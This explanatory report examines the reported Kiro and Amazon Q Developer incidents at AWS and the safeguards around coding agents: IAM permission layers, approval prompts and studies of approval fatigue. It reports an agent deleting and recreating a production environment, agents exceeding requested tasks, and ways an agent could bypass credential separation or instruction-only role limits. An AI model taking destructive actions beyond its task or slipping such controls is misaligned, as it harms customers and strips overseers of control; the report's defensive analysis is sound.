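# The safeguards AWS added for AI coding agents after the Kiro and Amazon Q Developer incidents

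## What happened in the two incidents, and what is disputed

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents computing power, storage and software to other organisations over the internet. AWS, Google and Microsoft together provide most of the world's cloud computing, according to OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025). In December 2025 an AWS service in mainland China failed for a reported 13 hours after engineers let one of Amazon's own AI tools make changes to it. Two months later the Financial Times (FT) reported the failure and an earlier incident involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI, and that it had since added "numerous safeguards", two of which it has named.

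### The tools and the service

Engineers call the live systems that customers use "production", to distinguish them from the copies on which they test changes. A coding agent is an AI system that writes code, runs commands and changes systems on a user's behalf. A simpler coding assistant suggests commands but leaves the programmer to decide whether to run them.

Kiro is AWS's coding agent, which Amazon sells to customers and uses internally. AWS released a preview on 14 July 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *AWS launches Kiro*, 2025). *Introducing Kiro*, the launch post by Swaminathan and Singh, two of the AWS managers responsible, describes a tool that turns a short request into written requirements, then a technical design, then a list of tasks for the agent to carry out. The post presents getting prototypes into production as Kiro's strength.

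Amazon Q Developer is AWS's earlier AI coding assistant. Programmers installed it as a plug-in for their code editor and used it to generate code, find bugs and ask questions. It later gained agent features. AWS will end support for the plug-ins on 30 April 2027 and is telling customers to move to Kiro, according to its *Amazon Q Developer end-of-support announcement*.

The service that failed in December was AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to view and analyse their AWS spending. AWS says it shows up to 13 months of past data and forecasts the next 18 months. During an outage, customers can't use it to check their spending, but their websites, databases and other systems keep running.

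### What the Financial Times reported

The FT published its report late on 19 February 2026 US time, which was 20 February in London. Its account of the December incident relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to their account, as relayed in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Kiro make certain changes in mid-December, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Nobody has published the exact day. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) gives 15 December, with an editor's note that the date is approximate.

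An environment is the collection of servers, settings and connected services on which a piece of software runs. Deleting and rebuilding a test environment is an ordinary way to repair it, since no customer depends on it and a rebuild is often quicker than finding the fault. In production, the same action takes the service away from customers until the rebuild is complete. The reported decision may have been a standard repair in a place where it did a lot of harm, but nobody outside Amazon can tell without knowing what Kiro had to work with.

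The FT's sources also said that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave the tools the same permissions as the engineer. In both incidents, they said, the engineers did not need a second person's approval before making changes, which AWS would normally require. One senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

The FT's account of what Kiro did comes from anonymous sources. Reuters, GeekWire and the trade press obtained their own statements from Amazon, but they all cite the FT for Kiro's actions, so their coverage does not strengthen that account. However, Amazon's replies support the FT's report on several points.

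### Amazon's account

Amazon made nearly the same central claim in its answers to the FT before publication, in statements to other outlets, and in a blog post on the afternoon of 20 February titled *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*. In the post, Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", and more narrowly to a misconfigured role. An AWS role is an identity that a person or program takes on to do a task, with permissions that determine what they can do. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected".

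Amazon concluded from this that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or with none. It called the presence of AI tools a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, but many commentators reject that description.

Amazon described the event as "extremely limited". It affected a single service in one of AWS's 39 Regions (geographic clusters of data centres) and did not affect computing, storage, database or AI services. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Engadget noted that the company also objects to the word "outage" for such events and prefers "brief service interruption". Amazon has not said how long the interruption lasted, which the FT reported as 13 hours.

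The figure of one in 39 is accurate but flattering. AWS has two Regions in mainland China, Beijing and Ningxia, which local companies operate. Amazon Web Services China requires customers to open a separate Chinese account to use them, so for those customers the relevant total is two, not 39. Amazon's spokespeople told Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh of Reuters that the event affected one of the two mainland Regions, but the blog post gives only the larger total. Corey Quinn, a consultant on AWS costs and a persistent critic of the company, made a broader claim in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026). He wrote, without citing a source, that Cost Explorer went down for the whole Chinese partition, AWS's term for a group of Regions with separate accounts.

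The absence of inquiries is not very informative either, because customers use Cost Explorer only occasionally and many could miss a half-day failure. Amazon also did not say whether its count includes inquiries to the Chinese companies that operate the Regions.

Amazon's rebuttal agrees with the FT's account more than its tone suggests. Both describe a Cost Explorer failure in mainland China in December, an engineer using Kiro, and permissions that were too broad. Amazon also announced that it has since made peer review mandatory, which is consistent with the FT's claim that the engineer didn't need anyone else's approval. The two accounts differ on how serious the event was and whether the user or the AI was to blame. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the most striking detail, that Kiro deleted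 a production environment.

### The second incident

Far less is publicly known about the Amazon Q Developer incident. Multiple Amazon employees told the FT about it and said the December interruption was at least the second in recent months involving the company's AI tools, which would make the Q Developer incident the earlier of the two. The Reuters summary by Palyekar and colleagues places both in December, but other summaries of the same report do not, so the month is uncertain. No outlet has reported which system failed, for how long, or what the agent did to it. The senior AWS employee said that in both cases the engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention".

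Amazon's position on this incident changed over about a day. In its answers to the FT, it acknowledged a second incident but said it had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". It also blamed this incident on user error, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, which applies Amazon's phrase "user error, not AI error" to the incidents in the plural. In the blog post that followed, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". After GeekWire covered the post, an AWS spokesperson contacted the site to say that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, outside the AWS business, and that the FT was wrong on this point.

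These statements can all be true if read very literally. An event in another part of Amazon would not affect a customer-facing AWS service, and it would be false to say that it had affected AWS. But anyone who read only the blog post would think there had been no second incident, and it took an update to a news story to correct that impression. The emailed statement does not help Amazon's case either, because the copies that The Decoder and TechRadar printed introduce the new safeguards with the words "Following these events". The plural may be loose drafting, or it may mean that Amazon treated the two incidents as one problem.

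The remaining dispute is over whether the second incident happened in AWS or elsewhere in Amazon. The senior employee who told the FT "We've already seen at least two production outages" works for AWS, but "we" could mean AWS or Amazon as a whole. The evidence supports only that a second incident took place somewhere in Amazon, reportedly with Q Developer involved, and that Amazon denies it was in AWS.

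The two incidents are separate from the July 2025 security breach of the Q Developer extension for the code editor VS Code, in which an attacker used an access token with too broad a scope to plant malicious instructions in the extension. They are also separate from the March 2026 outages on Amazon's retail site, which drew a second public rebuttal from the company.

### Which safeguards Amazon has named

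Mandatory peer review for production access is the only safeguard Amazon mentions in all three of its responses: its answers to the FT, the emailed statement and the blog post. Peer review requires a second person to approve a change, or access to production, beforehand.

Staff training, the other named safeguard, is less well documented, since the FT's report is the only source for it. In the passage as The Decoder reproduces it, the quotation marks enclose only "implemented numerous safeguards", so the mention of training may be the newspaper's paraphrase of what Amazon told it. Amazon did not mention training in the blog post. Training is also absent from the emailed statement, as printed by The Decoder and TechRadar and quoted at length in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

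Amazon's statements also mention two safeguards that were not new. The first is the approval prompt, in which the agent asks its own user to confirm an action before it acts. In defending the existing product, Amazon told several outlets that Kiro requests this approval by default and that users configure which actions it can take. The second is the Correction of Error (COE) process, Amazon's internal written review of an incident, its causes and the fixes, which Amazon says is more than two decades old.

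Amazon has not announced limits on agent permissions in these statements, though summaries of the episode often add them to the list. If the trouble was a role with too many permissions, Amazon presumably removed some. But correcting one engineer's role is a much smaller step than setting a general rule about what agents may do, and Amazon has publicly claimed neither. *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026), a personal blog post that the AI Incident Database reproduces among its reports on the case, lists "new controls specifically for AI tool usage" among Amazon's responses and gives no source.

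The peer review rule has also changed in retelling. Quinn describes it as covering "AI-generated production changes", while Amazon's phrase is "production access", with no mention of AI. Quinn's version depends on who or what wrote the change, whereas Amazon's depends on who is trying to get into the live system. The Stack noted at the time that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer, or whether the rule applies when an agent requests access.

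"Numerous" ought to mean more than two. Amazon has not described the others, or given a reason for leaving them out.

### What Amazon has not published

Amazon wrote an internal postmortem on the failure, according to the FT, and TechRadar confirms that the company never shared it publicly. AWS publishes such reviews after its largest failures, roughly one a year by The Stack's count. After a fault on 20 October 2025 disrupted Snapchat, Ring and many other services, AWS released a detailed timeline that traced the problem to a hidden defect in the automated system managing internet addresses for one of its databases. Losing a billing tool for half a day in one Chinese Region would not have met that standard, so the lack of a public postmortem is normal AWS practice and not in itself a sign of concealment. Outsiders still have to judge the safeguards without knowing exactly what they were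 meant to prevent.

Amazon has not disclosed what task the engineer gave Kiro or how the engineer worded it. It also has not disclosed whether Kiro showed an approval prompt before the deletion, what any such prompt contained, or whether the engineer had turned prompts off. It is unknown which commands Kiro ran, or how much of the 13 hours went to noticing the problem, understanding it and rebuilding.

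Others have supplied some of the missing details. Quinn wrote that Kiro "executed a CloudFormation teardown-and-replace". CloudFormation is the AWS service that builds a whole set of cloud resources from a written template and can delete the set in one operation, so this fits the phrase "delete and recreate". He may have heard it from someone who knows, but he doesn't say so. Neither Amazon nor the FT's sources, as other outlets relay them, mention CloudFormation, so it remains one commentator's account. The personal blog post gives a stage-by-stage timeline, from the first trigger to the final checks on the rebuilt environment, also without a source. Command logs and counts of deleted servers circulate online too, but none of them traces back to Amazon or to a reporter with sources inside it.

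## Limits on what an agent is permitted to do

If Kiro deleted a production environment, as the FT's sources say, the credentials it was using permitted the deletion. AWS checks every request against permissions before carrying it out, whether the request comes from a coding agent or from a command a person types. If the permissions don't cover an action, it fails, whatever the agent has concluded and whether or not its user is watching.

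### How an agent gets its permissions

Kiro usually runs on an engineer's own computer. To change anything in AWS, it needs credentials, the digital keys that prove who is making a request, and it takes them from that computer. In the AWS re:Post setup guide *install kiro and agent toolkit for aws to manage your aws environment*, users configure credentials locally so that the connecting software can authenticate with them. AWS explains in its troubleshooting advice for the toolkit that the software "uses your credentials", so users need the same permissions as they would for a direct request.

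The agent inherits whatever permissions the engineer's role allows. If an engineer can delete a database, so can the agent, even if nobody decided that it should. The FT's sources described this arrangement inside Amazon. According to The Decoder, the company told the FT that the December engineer's excess permissions were "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The two issues are hard to separate when permissions are inherited, because any mistake in the user's access is also a mistake in the agent's.

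In the AWS guide *Secure AI agent access patterns to AWS resources using Model Context Protocol*, AWS architect Riggs Goodman warns customers that developers often let agents use administrator credentials, shared roles or even production roles. Companies can tolerate broad roles for people because people recognise a live system and think before deleting it. An agent with the same role lacks that judgement and can make thousands of requests in seconds.

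The standard remedy is least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the permissions its task needs. For ordinary software, a company can read the code, list every request the program makes and permit only those. That doesn't work for an agent, because it chooses its actions while it runs. Goodman suggests asking instead how much damage the agent could do if it acted outside its intended purpose. In one of his examples, an agent analysing storage costs mistakes heavily used production data for unused data and deletes it to save money. With read-only access, the same mistake would have led only to a bad recommendation.

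Least privilege for an agent starts with a separate role that has fewer permissions than the engineer's. This safeguard depends on the engineer choosing that role in the agent's configuration file, and the engineer's other credentials are still on the same computer. *HowTo give Kiro safe access to your AWS environment* (2026), a practitioner's guide, addresses the problem of those other credentials by starting Kiro with settings that point to a separate credentials file. The user then asks Kiro to list the credential profiles it can find. If the list includes an administrator profile for production, the separation has failed.

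The settings change where AWS's tools look for credentials, but the other credential files stay on the disk, and an agent that can run ordinary commands could still open them. The promise that Kiro "physically cannot see your other accounts" is therefore too strong.

### How AWS decides whether to allow an action

AWS's permission system, Identity and Access Management (IAM), works from policies, which are documents that allow or deny particular actions on particular resources. Several kinds can apply to one request:

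- An identity policy belongs to a role or user and grants its ordinary permissions.
- A permissions boundary sets a ceiling for one role or user and grants nothing itself.
- Organisation-wide policies set a ceiling for whole accounts. Service control policies limit what the identities in a company's accounts can do, and resource control policies limit what anyone can do to the resources in them.
- A session policy sets a ceiling for one session, the limited period in which a person or program uses a role.
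- A resource policy belongs to a resource, such as a storage bucket, and lists who may use it.

AWS (2025) documents the order of the check. For a role acting within a single account, it runs roughly as follows:

1. AWS searches all the policies for an explicit deny, a statement that forbids the action. If it finds even one, it refuses the request and the check ends.
2. If the company uses organisation-wide policies, they must allow the action.
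3. AWS reads any policy on the resource itself, which can grant permission on its own.
4. The role's identity policy must allow the action, unless a resource policy has already done so.
5. If the role has a permissions boundary, the boundary must allow the action.
6. If the session has a session policy, that policy must allow the action too.

A policy that doesn't mention an action does not allow it. AWS calls this an implicit deny, and it is the default for nearly every identity.

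An action therefore needs every applicable limit to allow it and no policy to deny it. For a resource with no policy of its own, the rule in symbols is:

permitted actions = (I ∩ B ∩ O ∩ S) − D

Here I is the set of actions that the identity policy allows. B, O and S are the sets allowed by the permissions boundary, the organisation-wide policies and the session policy, respectively, and D is the set of actions that any policy explicitly denies. ∩ keeps only the actions that appear in every set, so adding a limit can shrink the result but never enlarge it. If a limit isn't in use, its letter is left out.

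AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains that resource policies, by contrast, add to the permissions in the identity policy, so within one account either policy is normally enough to allow an action. The main exception to the rule is a resource policy that grants access directly to one particular session of a role. That grant works even when the identity policy, the boundary and the session policy all omit the action. A grant to the role as a whole only works if the boundary and the session policy also allow the action.

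Encryption keys and roles have stricter access rules than most resources because their own policies must allow the person or program using them. The root user, the identity that comes with an AWS account, starts with full access, while other identities start with none. Requests from one account to another follow separate rules.

For a very dangerous action, an explicit deny is safer than a limit that only omits the action from what it allows. A resource policy can sometimes permit an omitted action, but it can't override an explicit deny.

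Layered limits help with the kind of mistake Amazon described. Goodman recommends that a company's security team attach a permissions boundary to each agent role, so that the role can't exceed its intended permissions "even if misconfigured". A correctly configured boundary that didn't allow deletion would have stopped the reported deletion in December, despite the misconfigured role that Amazon blamed. AWS had offered permissions boundaries for years by then, but Amazon hasn't said whether the role had one.

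### A worked example

The following example is invented and doesn't describe Amazon's actual setup. A company runs a billing report in a production environment. An engineer's role allows them to create, update and delete that environment and read its logs. The report develops a fault, and the engineer asks a coding agent to fix it.

| Action | Agent inherits the role | Agent's session is read-only | Policy denies the agent deletion alone |
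|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Update the environment | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| Create an environment | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| Delete the environment | Allowed | Refused | Refused |

Suppose the agent tries to delete the environment and rebuild it. If it has simply inherited the role, AWS allows the deletion because the identity policy permits it, no policy denies it, and no further limits apply. Customers then have no billing report until the agent finishes rebuilding the environment.

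In a read-only session, the identity policy still allows the agent to delete the environment, but the session policy doesn't, so AWS denies the request. The agent can read the logs, diagnose the problem and propose a repair. The engineer, whose own session has no such limit, can then carry out the repair or reject it. Read access still has risks, since logs and databases can contain private data.

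If a policy denies only deletion, the agent can still repair the environment with an update, or build a second one and leave the original running. If the agent tries to delete and recreate the environment, the deletion fails and the report stays up.

A policy that only denies deleting the environment leaves other ways to cause an outage. An update that cuts the number of servers to zero would take the report offline without deleting the environment. If AWS offers a separate command for deleting the underlying database, the policy has to deny that too. Starting from read-only access and adding rights is safer than starting from full access and removing them, because a right the company forgets to add leaves the agent stuck, while one it forgets to remove could let the agent cause an outage.

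### Telling an agent's request from a person's

In the example, the engineer can keep the right to delete while the agent loses it only if AWS can tell the two apart. When both use the same role in the same way, their requests look alike, so the company can't restrict one without the other. A permissions boundary on the shared role would stop both from deleting things.

One solution is to mark the agent's requests. Agents often reach other systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to tools and data. Programs called MCP servers provide the tools, and AWS runs several for its customers. In *Understanding IAM for Managed AWS MCP Servers*, from March 2026, AWS described two attributes that these servers attach to the requests they pass on. The first, aws:ViaAWSMCPService, is "true" for any request that comes through one of the servers, and the second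 identifies the server.

A company can then write a policy that denies deletion whenever the first attribute is true. A command the engineer types doesn't carry the attribute, so the policy doesn't block it. AWS adds the attributes inside its own service, where the caller can't forge them. AWS still described them as recent in March, so they may not have been available during the December incident.

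Goodman acknowledges a large gap in this scheme. Kiro and similar agents can also run ordinary commands on the engineer's computer, including AWS's command-line tool, which sends unmarked requests straight to AWS with the engineer's credentials. AWS gives unmarked requests the engineer's full rights, so a policy that stops an agent from deleting a file through the MCP server won't stop it from deleting the same file from the command line. Goodman advises relying on limits to the underlying role, which apply to both routes, and removing the agent's general-purpose command tools where possible.

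Requests from an agent on an engineer's laptop are harder to mark, but *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) presents a demonstration tool that issues AWS credentials on the laptop and records whether the engineer or an agent asked for them. Detecting the agent is fairly easy because coding agents label the programs they start. Claude Code, for instance, sets a variable containing its session identifier.

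Proving this to a remote system is difficult because an agent could tamper with the reporting tool. Steele's demonstration, for which AI wrote all the code, uses a feature of macOS 27 that lets a server verify that a request came from an unaltered copy of an app. The log entry then records the agent, its session and the laptop, so an administrator can trace a missing storage bucket to a particular conversation. Steele describes the detection as best-effort because a malicious agent could start a program without the label. The design is therefore better suited to an agent that makes an honest mistake, as the FT's sources described, than to one under an attacker's control.

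A more thorough solution is to give each agent its own identity. AWS announced a preview called IAM for agents on 1 December 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026). 林 (2026) reports in *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* that agents that previously shared a role can get separate credentials that expire within hours. One type lasts at most an hour, and another lasts 12 hours unless an administrator shortens it. The preview has built-in support for three AWS services, all for software that runs in the cloud, but not for agents on an engineer's laptop.

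A separate identity doesn't by itself narrow an agent's permissions. AWS's stated principle, which KBY Technologies quotes, is to give each agent "no more access than the person it's working for". Amazon says the person in the December incident had too much access, so an agent limited by this principle could still have had too much.

When an agent signs in on an employee's behalf to AWS's service for agents that operate desktop programs, AWS authenticates and logs the agent and the employee separately, but the agent works with the employee's existing permissions, according to 최 (2026), in *'누구 대신 일했나' 남긴다⋯AWS, 기업용 AI 에이전트에 업무 과정 기록 기능 도입*. Companies can set different permissions for each agent. Unless they do, they get a better record of the agent's actions without any added restriction on them.

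### How Kiro's own operations team limits its agent

One Amazon team runs the servers that carry users' requests from Kiro to the underlying AI models, and it uses Kiro to investigate its own alarms. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, August 2026) is the team's detailed account of the limits it places on the agent.

When an alarm opens a ticket, a program starts a Kiro session. The agent searches logs and other records, tests competing explanations and posts a diagnosis with its evidence. In Somarouthu's main example, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning and the diagnosis was ready 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. The engineer on call read it, decided what to do and typed one sentence. The agent completes about 250 investigations in a representative month, with a median time of 13.6 minutes.

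The agent has ReadOnly access to the team's AWS accounts. Each unattended session starts with a read-only role from an approved list, and a request for administrator rights returns an error. The system issues credentials for one session and restricts them to the AWS calls the agent requested for its declared task. Somarouthu's principle is that "security comes from infrastructure, not just prompts". If an agent misreads or ignores an instruction not to change anything, AWS will still refuse the change.

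Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls are reads and says "the rest can be gated", meaning held behind a check. The figure shows that investigating an incident is mostly reading, but it doesn't show the same for repairing one, because the team collected it from an agent that has read-only access to AWS by default. The other 3.1% of calls are presumably mostly actions in other systems, such as posting to tickets. A percentage is also a poor measure of danger, since one deletion among thousands of reads can cause an outage.

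Engineers keep several decisions for themselves. One of the team's corrections to the agent was "never resolve a ticket or change severity; only humans do that". The agent increasingly drafts repairs to code or alarm thresholds, but a person must review each one. In the same week, engineers told it to stop asking permission before drafting a code change, because the later review serves as the approval. Somarouthu concludes that no single level of autonomy is right and that every action needs its own rule.

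The ban on resolving tickets is in the agent's steering file, a set of written instructions that it reads as it works. Somarouthu doesn't say whether the ticket system would also refuse the action. The read-only limit is stronger because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

Under the same limits, Kiro could have diagnosed the Cost Explorer fault in December and proposed a rebuild, but AWS would have refused the deletion. Somarouthu doesn't mention that incident or say when the team adopted its limits. The post shows that at least one Amazon team found an agent with read-only access useful enough to run every day. It appears on a blog that promotes the product, and it isn't evidence of a rule across Amazon.

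### Whether narrow permissions make agents less useful

An agent with read-only access can't repair anything, and many companies want agents so that engineers don't have to do the repairs. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, reports that many users feel human review defeats the purpose of automation because agents are constantly waiting for people. Narrow permissions cause the same delay whenever AWS refuses an action and an engineer has to step in.

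These limits can also leave an agent stuck partway through a task, because someone has to predict which permissions the task needs and may guess wrong. In the invented example, an agent allowed to delete the environment but not create one could take the billing report down and then be unable to restore it. The easy fix is to grant more permissions, and Goodman warns that developers tend to add them one at a time without removing old ones. An agent that began with read-only access can end up able to delete things across several services.

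The usual approach is to give an agent few rights most of the time and more for a single task. Classmethod's *Safe AWS operations with AI* describes a setup for Kiro that resembles sudo, the Unix command that temporarily gives a user administrator powers. Kiro normally uses a read-only role. To make a change, the user switches to a second agent profile, which is instructed to use a role with more rights and to confirm each change with the user.

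This setup is weak because only the agent's instructions separate the two roles. The read-only role is able to take on the stronger one, so a read-only agent could switch to it despite those instructions. timebound-iam, a tool featured in a DEV Community post, can have the same problem. It issues short-term credentials for a role that the user has defined. The setup relies on written rules to make the agent use the tool, and those rules won't stop an agent from using broader credentials it finds elsewhere on the computer.

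The reply works only if the agent cannot raise its own rights. The Kiro operations team ensures this by returning an error when an unattended session requests administrator access. Steele suggests adding Touch ID, Apple's fingerprint check, to his laptop tool for sensitive roles. Software can't supply a fingerprint, so an engineer would have to be present.

Some designs let an agent do useful work without permission to change production. AWS's *Automated Incident Remediation with AWS DevOps Agent and Kiro CLI* describes a system in which Kiro proposes a code change to fix a problem, a developer approves it, and a separate deployment system applies it using its own permissions. Another option is to give the agent broad permissions in an AWS account that contains nothing customers use. Liam Greenamyre, an AWS product manager, discusses isolated accounts as safe places to run autonomous agents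 in RedMonk's *Inside the AWS Agent Toolkit with Liam Greenamyre* (2026), an interview sponsored by AWS.

AWS is also trying to reduce the need for people to step in. According to Wheatley, its Greenlight service, which went into preview on 1 December 2026, turns a company's written rules for its agents into fixed rules and uses mathematical proof to check that the agents will stay within them. KBY Technologies points out that fixed enforcement doesn't guarantee that the rules are the right ones.

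Temporary rights reduce the time in which an agent can do damage, but they offer no protection during that time. Credentials that expire after 15 minutes still last long enough to delete an environment. If the engineer in December had decided that the repair might require a deletion, a system of temporary rights could have given Kiro permission to delete for that task, and the reported deletion would have gone ahead.

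## Approval prompts and staff training

When a role permits a harmful action, the engineer using the agent may be the only person who can still stop it. Kiro can prompt that engineer for approval before it acts, and training can teach the engineer what to look for. Both controls depend on the judgment of one person, who is often busy with something else.

### Permission and approval

Kiro prompts the user to approve an action before it sends the request to AWS. AWS then decides from its policies whether the role has permission to perform the action.

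AWS will refuse a deletion that the role doesn't allow, even if an engineer approves it, but the role may also allow deletions the engineer would never want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to let agents do, reports that several participants had seen agents do more than asked without leaving the allowed workspace. Fixed permissions can't prevent this because they don't describe the task.

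In December, with an overly broad role and reportedly no second person's approval required, the main remaining check was the engineer's own.

### How Kiro asks for approval

Engineers can use Kiro in a code editor or in a terminal, a window for typed commands. In the editor, Kiro shows each proposed command with four choices, which Kiro's *Terminal integration* lists as Modify, Reject, Run, and Run and Trust. Run and Trust also approves similar commands in future. Kiro's *Managing tool permissions* lists the choices in the terminal as Yes, Trust and No.

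Amazon's statement that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action" is slightly too broad. Kiro reads the user's project files without asking, and the editor's default mode, Autopilot, also changes files without asking. But the statement holds for actions that could delete a cloud environment. Kiro's *Security considerations*, in a version dated 18 November 2025, says that the terminal version trusts only file reading by default. An engineer using it with those settings a month later should have seen a prompt before Kiro made any call to AWS.

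The editor also has a stricter mode called Supervised, in which Kiro pauses after each round of file edits and restores the old files if the user rejects the changes. In Autopilot, it keeps working, and the user can review or undo the edits later. Kiro's *Privacy and security* explains that Kiro has the same abilities in both modes. Commands need approval in both unless the user has already trusted them. The undo function restores files on the user's own computer, according to Kiro's *Autopilot*, so it would not bring back a deleted cloud environment.

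### What a user can approve in advance

Each time a user trusts a command, Kiro shows fewer approval prompts. In the terminal, the user picks how far the trust extends. For example, when Kiro prompts for approval to run "git pull --rebase", which fetches other programmers' changes, the user can trust that exact command, any "git pull" command, any command starting with "git", or every command. The choice lasts for the session.

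*Terminal integration* describes the editor's cruder system, which checks only how a command begins. A user who trusts everything starting with "npm", a tool for installing software packages, also approves any second command chained onto the same line. A separate denylist restores the approval prompt for any command containing certain text. The suggested list covers dangerous operations on the user's own computer, such as "rm -rf", which deletes files without asking, but none of AWS's deletion commands. An engineer who copied that list and trusted every command starting with "aws" would see no approval prompt before deleting a cloud environment.

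Terminal users can also turn off nearly all prompts with a setting called trust-all. *Security considerations* warns against using it in production and says that Kiro may interpret requests in unexpected ways. In one of its examples, Kiro might respond to "optimize my EC2 instances" (servers rented from AWS) by shutting down running servers. AWS described this type of accident about a month before the one in December.

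Kiro has since changed how it handles approvals. By November 2026, Kiro's *Permissions* described rules that allow an action, deny it or require a prompt. When several rules match, the strictest applies. Kiro now checks each part of a chained command separately. A company's administrators can also require prompts that an engineer's saved approvals can't remove. Amazon hasn't linked any of these changes to the December incident.

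### Whether Kiro asked in December

Amazon has not said publicly whether Kiro asked for approval before the reported deletion. AWS gave its most specific explanation in *What really caused that AWS outage in December?* (2026), a column dated 24 February. An AWS spokesperson told the columnist that the engineer "thought that they had narrower privileges than they actually had." The columnist also paraphrased the spokesperson as arguing that the error was not "the approved system request". This suggests that the engineer approved something, but AWS would not clarify what Kiro had asked or how the engineer had replied.

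The column opens by saying AWS had confirmed for the first time that its AI deleted and recreated the environment. But it quotes no such confirmation, and later criticises the company's public statement for leaving this out. The FT's sources are still the strongest evidence for the deletion.

If the deletion happened as those sources say, the engineer may have knowingly approved it, approved a command without realising what it would do, trusted such commands in advance, or turned off Kiro's approval prompts. The senior AWS employee's remark that engineers let the agent work "without intervention" fits best with prompts being off, but it could also describe an engineer who approved everything Kiro proposed.

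### Would a better-informed engineer have refused?

The spokesperson's explanation implies that an engineer who understood their privileges would have acted differently, but that depends on what the engineer saw. The table below compares two invented prompts for deleting and rebuilding the billing report's environment from the earlier example.

| | Vague prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Refresh the environment to fix the billing report?" | "Delete the billing report's production environment and build a new one?" |
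| What Kiro will delete | Not stated | The servers, their settings and all saved reports |
| Whether the user can undo it | Not stated | No. Rebuilding will take several hours, and any reports saved since the last backup will be lost |
| Who is affected | Not stated | Every customer, until the rebuild is complete |

The wording of an approval prompt affects an engineer's decision more than knowing the role's privileges does. An engineer who knew that the role could delete production might still approve the vague prompt, because it doesn't mention deletion. Even an engineer who was wrong about the role would have good reason to refuse the detailed prompt.

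That knowledge could matter more before any prompt appears. An engineer who believes that a role can't harm production has little reason to read prompts carefully, or even to leave them turned on. If that is what happened in December, the spokesperson's explanation is plausible, and a better-informed engineer might have supervised Kiro more closely.

The columnist thought Kiro had probably asked something vague, such as whether to clean up the environment and make it faster, but offered no evidence. Kiro's documentation, however, describes a prompt that shows the command itself. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in commercial agents show a raw command on a single line. A raw command is precise but can still be uninformative. For example, a deletion command may name an environment without showing what is in it or whether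 customers depend on it.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them and uninformative prompts to 31. In one example, the prompt showed a short, routine-looking command that ran a script, and approving it authorised whatever the script contained. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether the user can reverse an action.

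People sometimes approve actions they didn't request, even when the prompt describes them clearly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones, and 12 of them approved the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet that nobody had asked the assistant to delete.

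Those participants had no real files at risk, and some of the unrequested actions were harmless, such as phoning an airport to confirm a flight. An AWS engineer should be warier of a prompt about deleting production. But *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions had no meaningful effect on people's accuracy, though it helped them find errors faster and made them more confident. A detailed prompt would have made the engineer in December more likely to refuse, but it's impossible to know whether they would have.

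### How often people approve without reading

In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic, which makes the rival coding agent Claude Code, calls the loss of attention after many prompts "approval fatigue". The company later published some of the largest measurements of this effect in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to perform individual actions. Most of these requests are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do push back when they have a whole proposal to consider.

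Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one ordinary approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% refused when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

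The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than an engineer working in production. Anthropic was also arguing for a replacement, an AI model that checks each action. That model blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap between the testers and the model is too large to dismiss as marketing, but the testers' exact refusal rate may not apply to AWS engineers.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Of these users, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was still 61% among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Careful code review, a long-established habit in software teams, doesn't seem to carry over to approving an agent's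 actions.

A smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), asked 16 people about their habits before testing a new type of prompt. Only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. A choice made while distracted can therefore become a lasting setting. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off.

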